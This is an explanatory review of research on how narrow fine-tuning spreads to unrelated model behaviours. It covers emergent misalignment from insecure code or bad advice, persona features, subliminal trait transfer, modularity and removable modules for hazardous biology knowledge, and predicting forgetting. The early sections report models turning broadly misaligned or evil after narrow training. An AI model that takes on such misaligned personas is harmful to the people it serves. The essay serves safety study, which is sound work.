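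Removing the shared subspace throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice, so the subspace may have been necessary for learning to give bad advice at all. Removing it only after fine-tuning cut misalignment by just 36%. BLOCK-EM is better evidence that the narrow and broad effects can be separated.

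Steering a model away from a persona during fine-tuning can also increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona direction. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%, while steering along random directions caused no such rise. A model can evidently compensate for an intervention during training, so the effect of steering a finished model doesn't reliably predict the effect of using the same direction during fine-tuning.

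### Why the broad lesson can be easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine or about everything. Both lessons fit the data equally well, but the general one should not win automatically, because the data contains no reward for it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026), which found that the general solution is much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Drake and Eberstadt describe the same work as treating broad misalignment as the solution with the lower loss.

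A simple linear model shows how the broad lesson can take less change to the weights. Suppose every request for advice activates a shared feature with strength s, and each subject also has its own feature with strength t. Fine-tuning on medicine must raise a "bad answer" score by 1. If it changes the weight on the shared feature by b and the weight on the medical feature by w, then

s·b + t·w = 1

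The purely medical solution has b = 0 and w = 1/t. The solution with the smallest total squared change, which gradient descent finds in a linear model like this one, is b = s/(s² + t²) and w = t/(s² + t²). A question about money activates the shared feature but not the medical one, so its score rises by

s·b = s² / (s² + t²)

With s = 3 and t = 1, the score for money questions rises by 0.9, nearly as much as for medical ones. The squared change is 0.1, compared with 1 for the purely medical solution. The fraction s²/(s² + t²) is also the cosine between the activations for a medical question and a money question, so in this model similarity measured before training predicts the spread exactly. If the training data also included good answers about money, the broad solution would no longer fit the data and would lose its advantage.

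Real networks are not linear, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign of an easily reached narrow solution in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice under many learning-rate schedules and looked for a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but left the model better aligned. On their larger question sets, the biggest gap in alignment between two such runs was only about 2 to 5 points out of 100. However, they varied only the schedule, and changing the fine-tuning method can matter much more.

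Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The model gave misaligned answers to 3.4% of general questions after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. They also varied the rank of the LoRA matrices, which limits how many independent directions a change can use. Misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, while the model wrote insecure code somewhat more often. They suggest that training uses an existing persona when there is too little capacity to learn a solution for the code alone.

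Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced misalignment at a rate of about 22%, despite its greater capacity. With insecure code, the smaller 7- and 14-billion-parameter models also showed no peak at low ranks. Even so, the result for the 32-billion-parameter model is a problem for the defence, because the original model, the code and the test questions were identical under both methods. Any measure of relatedness based on those three would have given the same result for both, yet whether code and cruelty changed together depended on the method.

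### Similarity measured before training

The defence is true by definition if it counts two subjects as related whenever a change to one alters the other. But a developer would then find out which subjects were related only after the damage. Persona features found by comparing a model with its misaligned copies have a milder form of this problem, because someone had to produce the misalignment first. They still help to explain a known side effect, and the 20 features from finance did predict what would work in other subjects.

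To be useful, a measure of whether subjects are related within the model must be taken before fine-tuning. Inferring independence from that measure would still differ from what developers do when they pick control questions about "unrelated" subjects, because they judge by what the questions mean to people. If the model's activations group the questions differently, that explains the developers' mistake but does not make the original test any safer.

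People can judge a text's author as well as its subject. A reviewer who considers what sort of person would supply code with hidden flaws might well expect that person to be dishonest elsewhere, but might infer much less if the same code appeared in a security lesson.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested a measure that doesn't require such a guess. From real chatbot conversations, they chose 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning each model, they measured how far each question's activations were from the average activations of the fine-tuning questions, using 1 minus cosine similarity. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank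 correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness.

This is a substantial success for the testable defence, but the figure probably overstates the trend. Li and colleagues grouped the questions into bins of up to 20 and averaged the scores in each bin, which usually makes a trend look stronger than it is for single questions. They also reported results from the best layer for each model, although many other layers showed the trend. In three of the four datasets, open-ended questions were closer to the training data, so the distance may partly measure how much freedom a question allows. That explanation does not work for the fourth dataset, insecure code, where they found no strong link between open-endedness and distance.

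Distance stopped predicting how evil the answers were when the wording of a question changed but its meaning did not. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the eight standard questions about subjects such as boredom and money. The average evilness of the answers varied by 51 to 74 points between versions, depending on the model. Evilness correlated with distance at only −0.06 to −0.12 for these changes and −0.23 to +0.07 for paraphrases. A direction fitted to the scores from the 822 questions had a stronger correlation with evilness, 0.33 to 0.75, but those scores came from the fine-tuned model, so a developer could not have used the direction before fine-tuning.

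Zhang and colleagues used a linear model to predict the alignment score on each question after fine-tuning from 150 numbers summarising the question's activations before fine-tuning. It explained 20 to 50% of the variation on questions left out of the fit. Because they predicted final scores rather than changes in scores, some of this may reflect which questions tend to get harmful answers from any model. All the fine-tuned models in this test came from the Qwen family.

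The more a question overlapped with the training questions before fine-tuning, the more its activations tended to shift in the same direction as theirs during fine-tuning. At a middle layer, a curve based on this overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with about 3% for random directions. At the last layer, the curve accounted for only 26%. Overlap therefore predicts some internal changes better than it predicts behaviour.

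### Is it a persona or similarity to the data?

Li and colleagues offer representational distance as an alternative to the persona account. After fine-tuning, evilness fell with distance from the code dataset, with an average correlation of −0.75. When they instead prompted models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. They conclude from this that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona.

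The average obscures large differences among the four prompted models, whose correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. The comparison is still good evidence against a persona that affects all questions equally, but it is weaker evidence against persona features in general, because fine-tuning could activate one more strongly on questions that resemble the training data. In the linear model above, for example, the effect spreads through a shared feature and still follows the cosine exactly.

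Their other evidence is harder to reconcile with one common persona. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions that separated misaligned from aligned answers were similar after training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice, with an average cosine of 0.77. The cosine between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%.

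Nadaf, by contrast, found that code shared a persona subspace with the other subjects. Both results can be true, because Nadaf measured how the original model represents a described speaker, while Li and colleagues measured differences in models after fine-tuning. A model could represent reckless speakers similarly for code and medicine and still change differently when trained on each.

Format may account for part of the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as either advice or code, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. Subject and speaker therefore don't fully predict how far misalignment will spread.

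### Three reasons why subjects change together

The defence assumes that subjects change together because of an association in the training text. They could also change together because both need the same operation, as bibliographies and star tables both need addition, or because their directions happen to overlap in a crowded layer. These explanations can combine. For example, an association in the text could lead a model to learn a shared persona feature that helps compute answers on many subjects. But the explanations lead to different predictions about what would break the link between subjects.

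| Experiment | Shared cause in text | Shared computation | Accidental overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new model on the same text from different starting weights | Link usually returns | Link usually returns | Link usually changes or disappears |
| Train a new model on text without the association | Link weakens | Link remains | No systematic change |
| Fine-tune on the same content, presented as coming from a different kind of speaker | Spread changes | Spread changes little | Spread changes little |

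*Subliminal learning* looks like the accidental kind. A "student" model can acquire a trait of a "teacher" model by training on semantically unrelated data from it, such as number sequences, according to the summary of Cloud and colleagues' original work in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). This works only if the two share a base model. If the numbers contained a general clue to the trait, a student with a different base should be able to learn from it too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains the need for a shared base by treating the teacher as essentially a random network. On this account, another network would share the teacher's links between traits and numbers only if it started from nearly the same weights.

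*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) traced some of this transfer to the directions that a model uses for the words in its output vocabulary. The student could pick up a preference for a word even when training left that word out of the loss, because raising the probability of words with overlapping directions also raised that word's probability. Random words of similar frequency did not transfer the preference.

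Even here, the transfer is not entirely accidental. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer among 30 traits and found clusters of related traits that recurred across models and types of data. The training text or the meaning of the traits may therefore influence which other traits a model acquires.

Emergent misalignment does not fit the accidental pattern well. It appears in GPT-4o, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, which different companies trained separately, and researchers found features for things like sarcasm and malicious characters in all four. Presenting insecure code as teaching material also reduced the spread in GPT-4o, as we would expect if the spread had a shared cause in text.

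A measurement by Nadaf suggests that the speaker is only part of the explanation. The first training step on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers more than the first step on the educational version did, but the difference was about 7% of the movement common to both. Relative to gradient size, ordinary chat data moved the model in that direction slightly more than insecure code did. Most of the initial movement therefore came from something other than the implied intent, and Nadaf did not identify the cause.

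To look for the cause in text, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features that cause misalignment. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of such documents produced little misalignment, at most 4.6%, and often made the model's answers incoherent.

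They then had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. After training on these, up to 10.4% of Gemma 3 27B's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers came from random documents. The villainous content therefore contributed, but only when it took the form of an assistant's answers. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the format or the machine-written style made the difference. Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on human answers to chemistry questions, which suggests that machine-written text is not essential. The most downvoted answers had the strongest effect, but even the most upvoted ones caused some misalignment.

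None of this shows that villain stories gave the models these features. The documents came from a public collection that stood in for the models' undisclosed training text, and a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it. The direct test, in the middle row of the table, is to train models with and without such text, fine-tune both on insecure code and compare the spread. Vetter and colleagues lacked the computing budget for it. Zhang and colleagues cite a partial version by Tice and colleagues. *Alignment pretraining* (2026) found that alignment tendencies formed in pre-training continue to influence a model's later behaviour. This makes it more plausible that the text is a cause, but it is still an open question why training on narrow data has such broad effects, as Domingues and colleagues wrote in November 2026.

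## Do language models contain separable modules?

There is strong evidence that language models contain separable parts, even though one persona feature can change answers on many subjects. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) examines 46 tasks in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

They sorted the tasks into four domains, each of which relies on a different network in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty tested formal reasoning in arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine were about the physical world, such as whether an object floats, and nine were about people, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. Many of these exact tasks have never been tried in a brain scanner, so some of the assignments are educated guesses.

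### Finding the neurons that matter for a task

One way to find the neurons behind a task is to replace each neuron's activation in turn and see how the answer changes. These models have 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons each, so this would take millions of runs. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once:

1. Write two problems that differ slightly and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.
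2. Run the model on both, and record each neuron's activation on the original problem (z) and on the alternative (z′).
3. Compute L, the score the model gives to "101" minus the score it gives to "102".
4. Compute the slope ∂L/∂z, which is how fast L changes as the neuron's activation changes.
5. Multiply the difference in activation by the slope:

attribution = (z − z′) × ∂L/∂z

The result estimates how far L would fall if the neuron had its activation from the other problem. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the original problem and 1 on the other, with a slope of 0.5. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A neuron gets 0 if its activation is the same on both problems, however high, or if its activation changes without affecting the answer.

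The estimate treats the slope as constant, so it can be wrong when a neuron's effect is not proportional to its activation. Han and colleagues therefore also used ablation to test the neurons they found.

### Four kinds of reasoning

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest attribution, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They used the Jaccard index to measure how much these sets of neurons overlapped for every pair of tasks. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When they grouped the tasks by neuron overlap alone, the groups closely matched the four domains, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

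The lists for different domains were still far from independent. An index of 3.0% is about 60 times the roughly 0.05% expected for two random lists of this length.

In the ablation test, a model performed one task while the neurons chosen for another task were set to the activations they would have had on the alternative problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were in different domains. The difference was large in all six models.

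| Domain of the replaced neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain (points) | Drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. Language is the clearest case because replacing the neurons chosen for other domains also lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. Language and reasoning therefore show a double dissociation, in models that nobody designed to have one.

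Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, which might explain why they share neurons. To check this, Han and colleagues ran the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that can do the language tasks but usually ranks the same answer first for both versions of a reasoning problem. Overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap between them, compared with more than four times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was barely significant. GPT-2 received the same words as the large models, so vocabulary alone does not produce the full pattern. But GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller, and the top 0.1% of its neurons is only about 37, so its inability to reason may not be the only cause of the difference.

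A second check compared neuron overlap with prompt similarity. Grouping the tasks by sentence embeddings gave an agreement of only 0.39 with the four domains, and grouping them by shared vocabulary gave 0.12. Tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than their similarity in meaning would predict, although controlling for sentence embeddings shrank this effect considerably.

This makes the evidence for the modules more convincing, but it doesn't help anyone infer them from meaning, because embeddings only partly recovered their boundaries.

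### How far the separation reaches

Separation was strongest among the few most important neurons. Han and colleagues varied the length of the lists, and the table gives the average overlap across the six models and the drop in accuracy for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct at each length.

| Neurons chosen for each task | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap between domains (%) | Drop within domains (points) | Drop between domains (points) |
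|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Longer lists of neurons overlap more by chance, but chance would produce an overlap of only about 2.6% between lists of the top 5%. Replacing the top 5% for one kind of reasoning also substantially damaged performance in other domains. Each kind of reasoning seems to depend on a small set of specialised neurons and on many that other kinds also use.

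This helps to reconcile the result with the sequential-training study by Ding and colleagues, where maths and question answering had an index of 0.515 for their most active neurons. Ding and colleagues selected the top 10% of neurons, 100 times the share in Han and colleagues' main analysis, and ranked them by activity instead of by effect on the answer. A neuron that is equally active on every English question would rank high on activity but have an attribution of zero. Two tasks can therefore activate mostly the same neurons while small, separate groups determine which answer the model gives.

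The effect also depends on the type of ablation. Replacing a neuron's activation with its value from the alternative problem pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to their average activations, accuracy within the domain fell by 8.0 points for formal reasoning and 1.8 for physical reasoning, compared with 0.6 in other domains. The damage was still selective, but the model could do most of its physical reasoning without information from those neurons.

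The four domains are also very broad, and they differ in the kind of computation they need. Arithmetic and Python code, which most people consider different subjects, belong to the same domain and share many neurons. None of the 46 tasks tests whether a model's knowledge of chemistry is separate from its knowledge of history, which is closer to what people assume when they edit a fact or remove a subject from a model.

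Han and colleagues suggest that models keep these computations apart because text often needs several of them at once. Someone reading a detective novel, for example, may have to combine a deduction, a motive and the path of a bullet. This explanation is consistent with the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. If it is right, strong separation between kinds of reasoning gives us little reason to expect the same between unrelated subjects, because those subjects seldom come up together.

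### Separate functions on shared neurons

A search for specialised neurons can also miss existing separation between functions. Saha and colleagues distinguish three levels of modularity. At the strictest level, two functions use different neurons. At the middle level, they use subspaces at right angles to each other, though each subspace may involve every neuron. At the loosest level, the subspaces need not be at right angles.

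The two-neuron network with chess and volcano questions was separable at the middle level because its activations, (1, 1) and (1, −1), were perpendicular. If a volcano question instead produces (1, 0), the two directions are 45 degrees apart, and removing the chess direction by orthogonal projection changes the volcano activation to (½, −½). But any activation in this network can be written as a(1, 1) + b(1, 0), and setting a to zero removes the chess part while leaving (1, 0) unchanged.

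Saha and colleagues score a separation by deleting each part in turn and measuring the drop in accuracy on both tasks. The score is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the result is negative. For example, if deleting part A lowers accuracy by 60 points on task A and 10 on task B, and deleting part B lowers it by 50 points on task B and 5 on task A, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

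Researchers trained small recurrent networks on 11 tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and picking the stronger of two stimuli. When the neurons used the softplus function, these two tasks separated even at the level of neurons, with a separation score of 0.59. With tanh, a smooth function that levels off at both ends, the score was 0.00 for neurons, 0.37 for subspaces at right angles and 0.47 for general linear subspaces.

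The method did not find modules everywhere, as a sufficiently flexible one might. For two pairs of tasks that share a core computation, such as the same comparison with and without a delay, the best score at any setting was about 0.05. In another set of networks, the learned linear subspaces scored 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random subspaces with the same flexibility. As in the large language models, the method separated different computations.

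The evidence for language models is weaker because Saha and colleagues did not ablate anything in them. They looked for one subspace for grammar and another for meaning, then tested which sentences were closest together in each. In one model, the meaning subspace was 94% worse than the grammar subspace at retrieving sentences with the same structure. When each subspace had to be a set of neurons, it was only 33% worse.

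Retrieval shows that the information is arranged separately, but not that the model uses it separately. For example, in Saha and colleagues' own recurrent networks, one direction predicted 77% of the variation in motion strength in a task about motion and colour, but deleting that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

They also separated only two functions at a time. In the pentagon of five features in a plane, an edit can delete feature 1 and leave feature 2 untouched. But the direction of feature 3 equals −1 times direction 1 plus 0.62 times direction 2, so the same edit turns feature 3 into a weaker copy of feature 2. When a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, some pairs can be separable even though the features can't all be separated at once.

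### Ablation and training test different things

Ablating the neurons behind behaviour A tests whether behaviour B depends on their present activity. Training on A changes weights, which affects B only if B uses those weights. Two behaviours can therefore be independent under ablation but not under training, or the reverse.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct appears to pass the ablation test for separable modules but fail the training test. Replacing its neurons for formal reasoning, which includes code, lowered accuracy by 32.9 points in that domain and only 2.7 points in the others. Yet when Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the same model on insecure code, some of its answers to general questions became misaligned. These results are compatible because training can make a model more willing to upset someone without changing its ability to work out what would upset them, and none of the 46 tasks tests that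 willingness.

Unless a developer freezes part of the model, training can change any weight, including those outside the neurons that ablation identifies, such as weights in attention heads and in the many less specialised neurons.

The reverse can also happen. Two tasks may both fail without the same neuron, yet training on one may leave that neuron's weights unchanged, or change them without affecting the activations for the other task. Ablation would then overstate the risk that training on one task alters the other. Someone who plans to fine-tune a model therefore cannot rely on an ablation study to show which behaviours will stay the same.

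### Training a model to keep subjects apart

Ordinary training has no rule that sorts a network's contents by subject, but developers can add one. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) did this by controlling which weights each training example can change. The network processes each example as usual, but the training program multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask as it works backwards from the error. A mask value of 1 lets the update through and 0 blocks it, so developers can, for instance, let examples about viruses change only a chosen region. They can then delete that region after training.

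In the first experiment, a small network learned to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. During training, masks let pictures of 0 to 4 update the network only through the first half of this code, and pictures of 5 to 9 only through the second half. A separate decoder given only the second half reconstructed 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every picture of 0 to 4. Without the masks, a code learned from one group of digits also worked well for the other, so the masks caused the separation.

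Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one dimension of a language model's activations. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension, although the researchers had not routed them. They call this *absorption*. Once a region has useful features for a subject, the model also uses them on unlabelled text about that subject, which leaves less error for other regions to learn from. Relatedness in meaning influenced where the model stored information here, but only after the masks had assigned the subject to a region.

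Deleting a region can still badly damage performance on unrelated text. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words about virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on virology text by 1.69 and on ordinary educational text by 1.94. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text and tried to restore its performance on virology with two examples. The loss on virology remained 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The final model was selectively worse at virology, but the deleted neurons had not been independent of the rest of the model.

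Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. Biology articles could update only one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched those parts off, so the model had to learn to work without them. The rest of the text trained the whole model normally.

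After deletion, the model needed 92 million words or word pieces of biology text to regain an ordinary model's performance. A model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed by RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations on the unwanted subject, needed 13 million. This suggests that deletion had removed most of the knowledge, while RMU had mostly hidden it. The deletion method required about 5 to 6% more computation for the same performance on general subjects. It also left the model worse than an ordinary one at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted text, and they caution that it is far smaller than commercial models.

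In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several removable modules and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They compared their models with ones trained from scratch without the unwanted data, scoring each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match its performance. On children's stories, their model scored 0.94 on the general data after one training run, while the separately trained models scored 0.96 but required five runs.

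The developer has to choose how much to separate the module from the core of the model. If text on the module's subject can also update the core, the model learns the subject better, but more of that knowledge remains when the module is deleted.

Complete separation may be impossible because much of what a model needs for one subject is not specific to that subject, so no module for the subject could contain it. Roland and colleagues trained a model without any stories about deadlines, and it still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did after 65% of its training, because it had learned grammar, vocabulary and plot from other stories. Their own model scored 0.61 with its deadline module deleted.

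### Moving knowledge in a finished model

These methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to separate knowledge in *mixture-of-experts* models that were already trained. In these models, each layer has many small blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each word or word piece. They copied the eight experts in each layer that were used most for hazardous text relative to general text. They then trained the model so that hazardous text updated only the copies and general text only the originals.

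Deleting the new experts from one model, Intern-S2, lowered its accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, from 79.4% to 64.3%. Guessing would give 25%. Deleting the same number of other experts lowered accuracy only to 78.9%, so the new experts held some of the knowledge, but much of it was elsewhere. Jin and colleagues therefore also applied a light version of RMU to the remaining weights.

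After this clean-up, Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% on WMDP-Bio with the new experts attached and 32.4% without them. Its score on the general MMLU exam differed by only 2.9 points, though the whole procedure lowered it by 5.2 points compared with the original model. Most of the MMLU loss was in subjects close to the target. Across the three models tested, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the loss. The loss per question was roughly 8 to 17 times as large in these subjects as in the others, which is good support for the evidential form of the inference.

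Gemma 4 was an exception. Deleting its experts for cybersecurity lowered accuracy by 9.5 points on both hacking questions and school maths problems. MMLU fell by only 0.6 points, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage. The difference in maths shrank to 2.2 points after further fine-tuning.

### Does separation protect against later changes?

Jin and colleagues also trained the models on ordinary instruction data with life-science material removed. Qwen3.5's accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from 44.1% to 78.3% in a version treated only with RMU, and from 32.4% to 42.8% in the version with removable experts. The protection was weaker in Intern-S2, where the score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%. The experts stayed attached during this training and could absorb biology-related updates before they were removed. The result is therefore relevant to a developer's own later training,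 but it does not show what would happen if someone fine-tuned the public version without those experts.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested more directly whether separation reduces side effects. They trained six models on the same Wikipedia text and used Shilov and colleagues' method for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training. The longer they used it, the further apart the models' activations for biology and other subjects became. They then applied three ordinary unlearning methods that used no information about where biology was stored, rather than deleting the biology region.

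With two of the unlearning methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the least separated one, for the same amount of forgetting. With the third, the loss was only 1.3 times smaller, and the margins of error overlapped. The data and unlearning methods were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that overlap inside a model is a cause of collateral damage when its weights change. It is not conclusive, because the special training may have changed something else about the models.

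Unlearning damaged knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science more than knowledge of distant subjects. These three fields are closer to biology in meaning, but the unlearning methods also trained on text from the distant subjects to preserve knowledge of them, and used no text from these three. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of closeness in meaning from the effect of omitting that training.

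## Can anyone predict which unrelated behaviours will change?

Distance in meaning does not reliably predict side effects, so developers need to know whether anything else does. For *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) used OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two models with public training data. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each of 85 tasks, such as summarising, paraphrasing and answering questions. They measured how much worse each copy had become at predicting each of 141,876 documents from the original training data. The results for each model form a matrix of about 12 million entries, with one row per task and one column per document.

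For OLMo-1B, Jin and Ren compared these entries with four measures of similarity between a task and a document. Word overlap had a correlation of −0.05 with forgetting, similarity of activations 0.02, and similarity of gradients 0.06. The fourth measure, the product of a document's gradient and the actual change in the weights, had a correlation of −0.003, although it would predict the damage almost exactly if the change were small enough. They compressed the gradients with a random projection to save storage, which adds some noise, so the two gradient results may understate a real connection.

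Gradient similarity did much better at predicting the side effects of editing a fact. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) also reports a strong link after fine-tuning. It took benchmark questions whose gradients opposed those of the fine-tuning data (negative gradient similarity) and compared the most strongly opposed third with the most weakly opposed third. Qwen2.5 1.5B forgot 48.9% of the MMLU questions in the first group and 1.4% in the second. Comparing two extreme groups makes a link look stronger than a correlation over all the data would. Losing a right answer is also a different outcome from predicting a web page slightly worse, so gradients may be useful for predicting forgotten answers even though they failed on Jin and Ren's documents.

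### A simple pattern in the damage

Although similarity did not explain the forgetting, the matrix had a simple structure. A matrix has *low rank* if a few numbers for each row and each column are enough to reconstruct it. With rank 1, each task i has one number aᵢ for how damaging it is, each document j has one number bⱼ for how fragile it is, and the forgetting is their product:

forgetting of document j after task i ≈ aᵢ × bⱼ

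One formula predicts how much of a document is forgotten by multiplying a value for the task by a value for the document. If two tasks have values of 1 and 2, and two documents have values of 0.1 and 0.3, the first task causes forgetting of 0.1 and 0.3, and the second causes forgetting of 0.2 and 0.6. The second document is forgotten more in both cases, whatever the tasks are about. The formula accounted for over half of the variation in forgetting.

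Each further rank adds another product of the same form, which allows particular tasks to cause more forgetting of some documents. In OLMo-7B, for example, pages from the programming site Stack Overflow were forgotten less after training on summarisation and more after some kinds of paraphrasing. Rank 3 explained over 69% of the variation with about 426,000 numbers instead of 12 million. The pattern was also repeatable. When Jin and Ren retrained OLMo-7B on eight tasks with a different random seed, the forgetting in the two sets of runs had a correlation of 0.94.

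This structure lets a developer estimate most of the damage from a small sample, much as a shop recommends films to a customer who has rated only a few. After fine-tuning on a new task, Jin and Ren measured forgetting on 30 random examples. They used these measurements to estimate the new task's numbers, then combined those with the numbers already known for the other examples to predict forgetting on those examples. A second method looked for earlier tasks that had done similar damage to the same 30 examples.

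They tested this on a separate model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, by predicting which questions it would stop answering correctly. The predictions scored 58.16 on F1, which combines the share of predicted failures that were real with the share of real failures that were predicted. Guessing scored 6.4. An even simpler formula, which adds one number for the task to one for the question, scored 55.81, so most of the success came from knowing which questions were easily forgotten in general. A model trained to predict forgetting from text embeddings did nearly as well, at 55.46. On new categories of task, all the methods scored about 43 or 44.

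The method needs records of earlier fine-tuning runs on the same model, and the 30 measurements come from a model that is already at least partly fine-tuned, so it can't predict changes before training starts. Newer models were also harder to fit. With 19 tasks, rank 3 explained over 88% of the variation in Pythia and MPT, about 75% in OLMo-7B and 65% in OLMo2. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may be weaker in current ones.

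### Why moderately similar tasks can interfere most

Similarity could also matter in a way that a correlation would not show. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) reports seemingly conflicting results from image classifiers trained on one task and then another. A network trained to tell two kinds of object apart, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the second task was also about objects than when it was about animals. But when the first task included both animals and objects, a second task about objects made the network forget the object categories more than the animal ones.

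Their explanation was that the first network's training did not encourage it to represent animals and objects differently, whereas the second's did. To test this, they added a third category of miscellaneous images to a two-class first task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently. This could reduce forgetting even though the subjects of the two main tasks stayed the same.

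Their mathematical model keeps every layer fixed after the first task except the last. The output for an image x is θ·g(x), where g(x) is the list of fixed features and θ the weights that can still change. A training step on the second task changes the output for an old image x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ [g(x)·g(x′)] ∂L/∂f(x′)

The sum runs over the new images x′, and L is the loss on the second task. If the old and new images have no features in common, every product g(x)·g(x′) is zero and the network forgets nothing. If the tasks are identical, training on the second just continues training on the first. Forgetting can therefore occur only when the images share some features and the tasks differ.

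A version with one example per task shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the two examples' feature vectors have length 1 and the cosine between them is c. Suppose also that θ starts equal to the first example's features, so the first output is correctly 1. Training the second output to equal y then changes the first output by c(y − c).

| Cosine c | Change in first output if y = 1 | Change in first output if y = −1 |
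|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | −1.31 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 |

When both tasks need the same output, the error is largest if their examples are moderately similar. When they need opposite outputs, the error keeps growing as the examples become more alike.

Ramasesh and colleagues found the intermediate peak in a real network by training it on a second task that blended the first task's images and labels with those of a different task. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends, and milder when the second task was identical to the first or entirely different.

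Later work shows that the peak depends on the setting. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) derives the peak for models with many spare parameters, but in models with barely enough parameters, the least similar tasks cause the most forgetting. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) separates similarity in the features that two tasks use from similarity in how the output uses those features. When one type of similarity was held fixed, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of the other, but the two types affected how quickly the network forgot in different ways.

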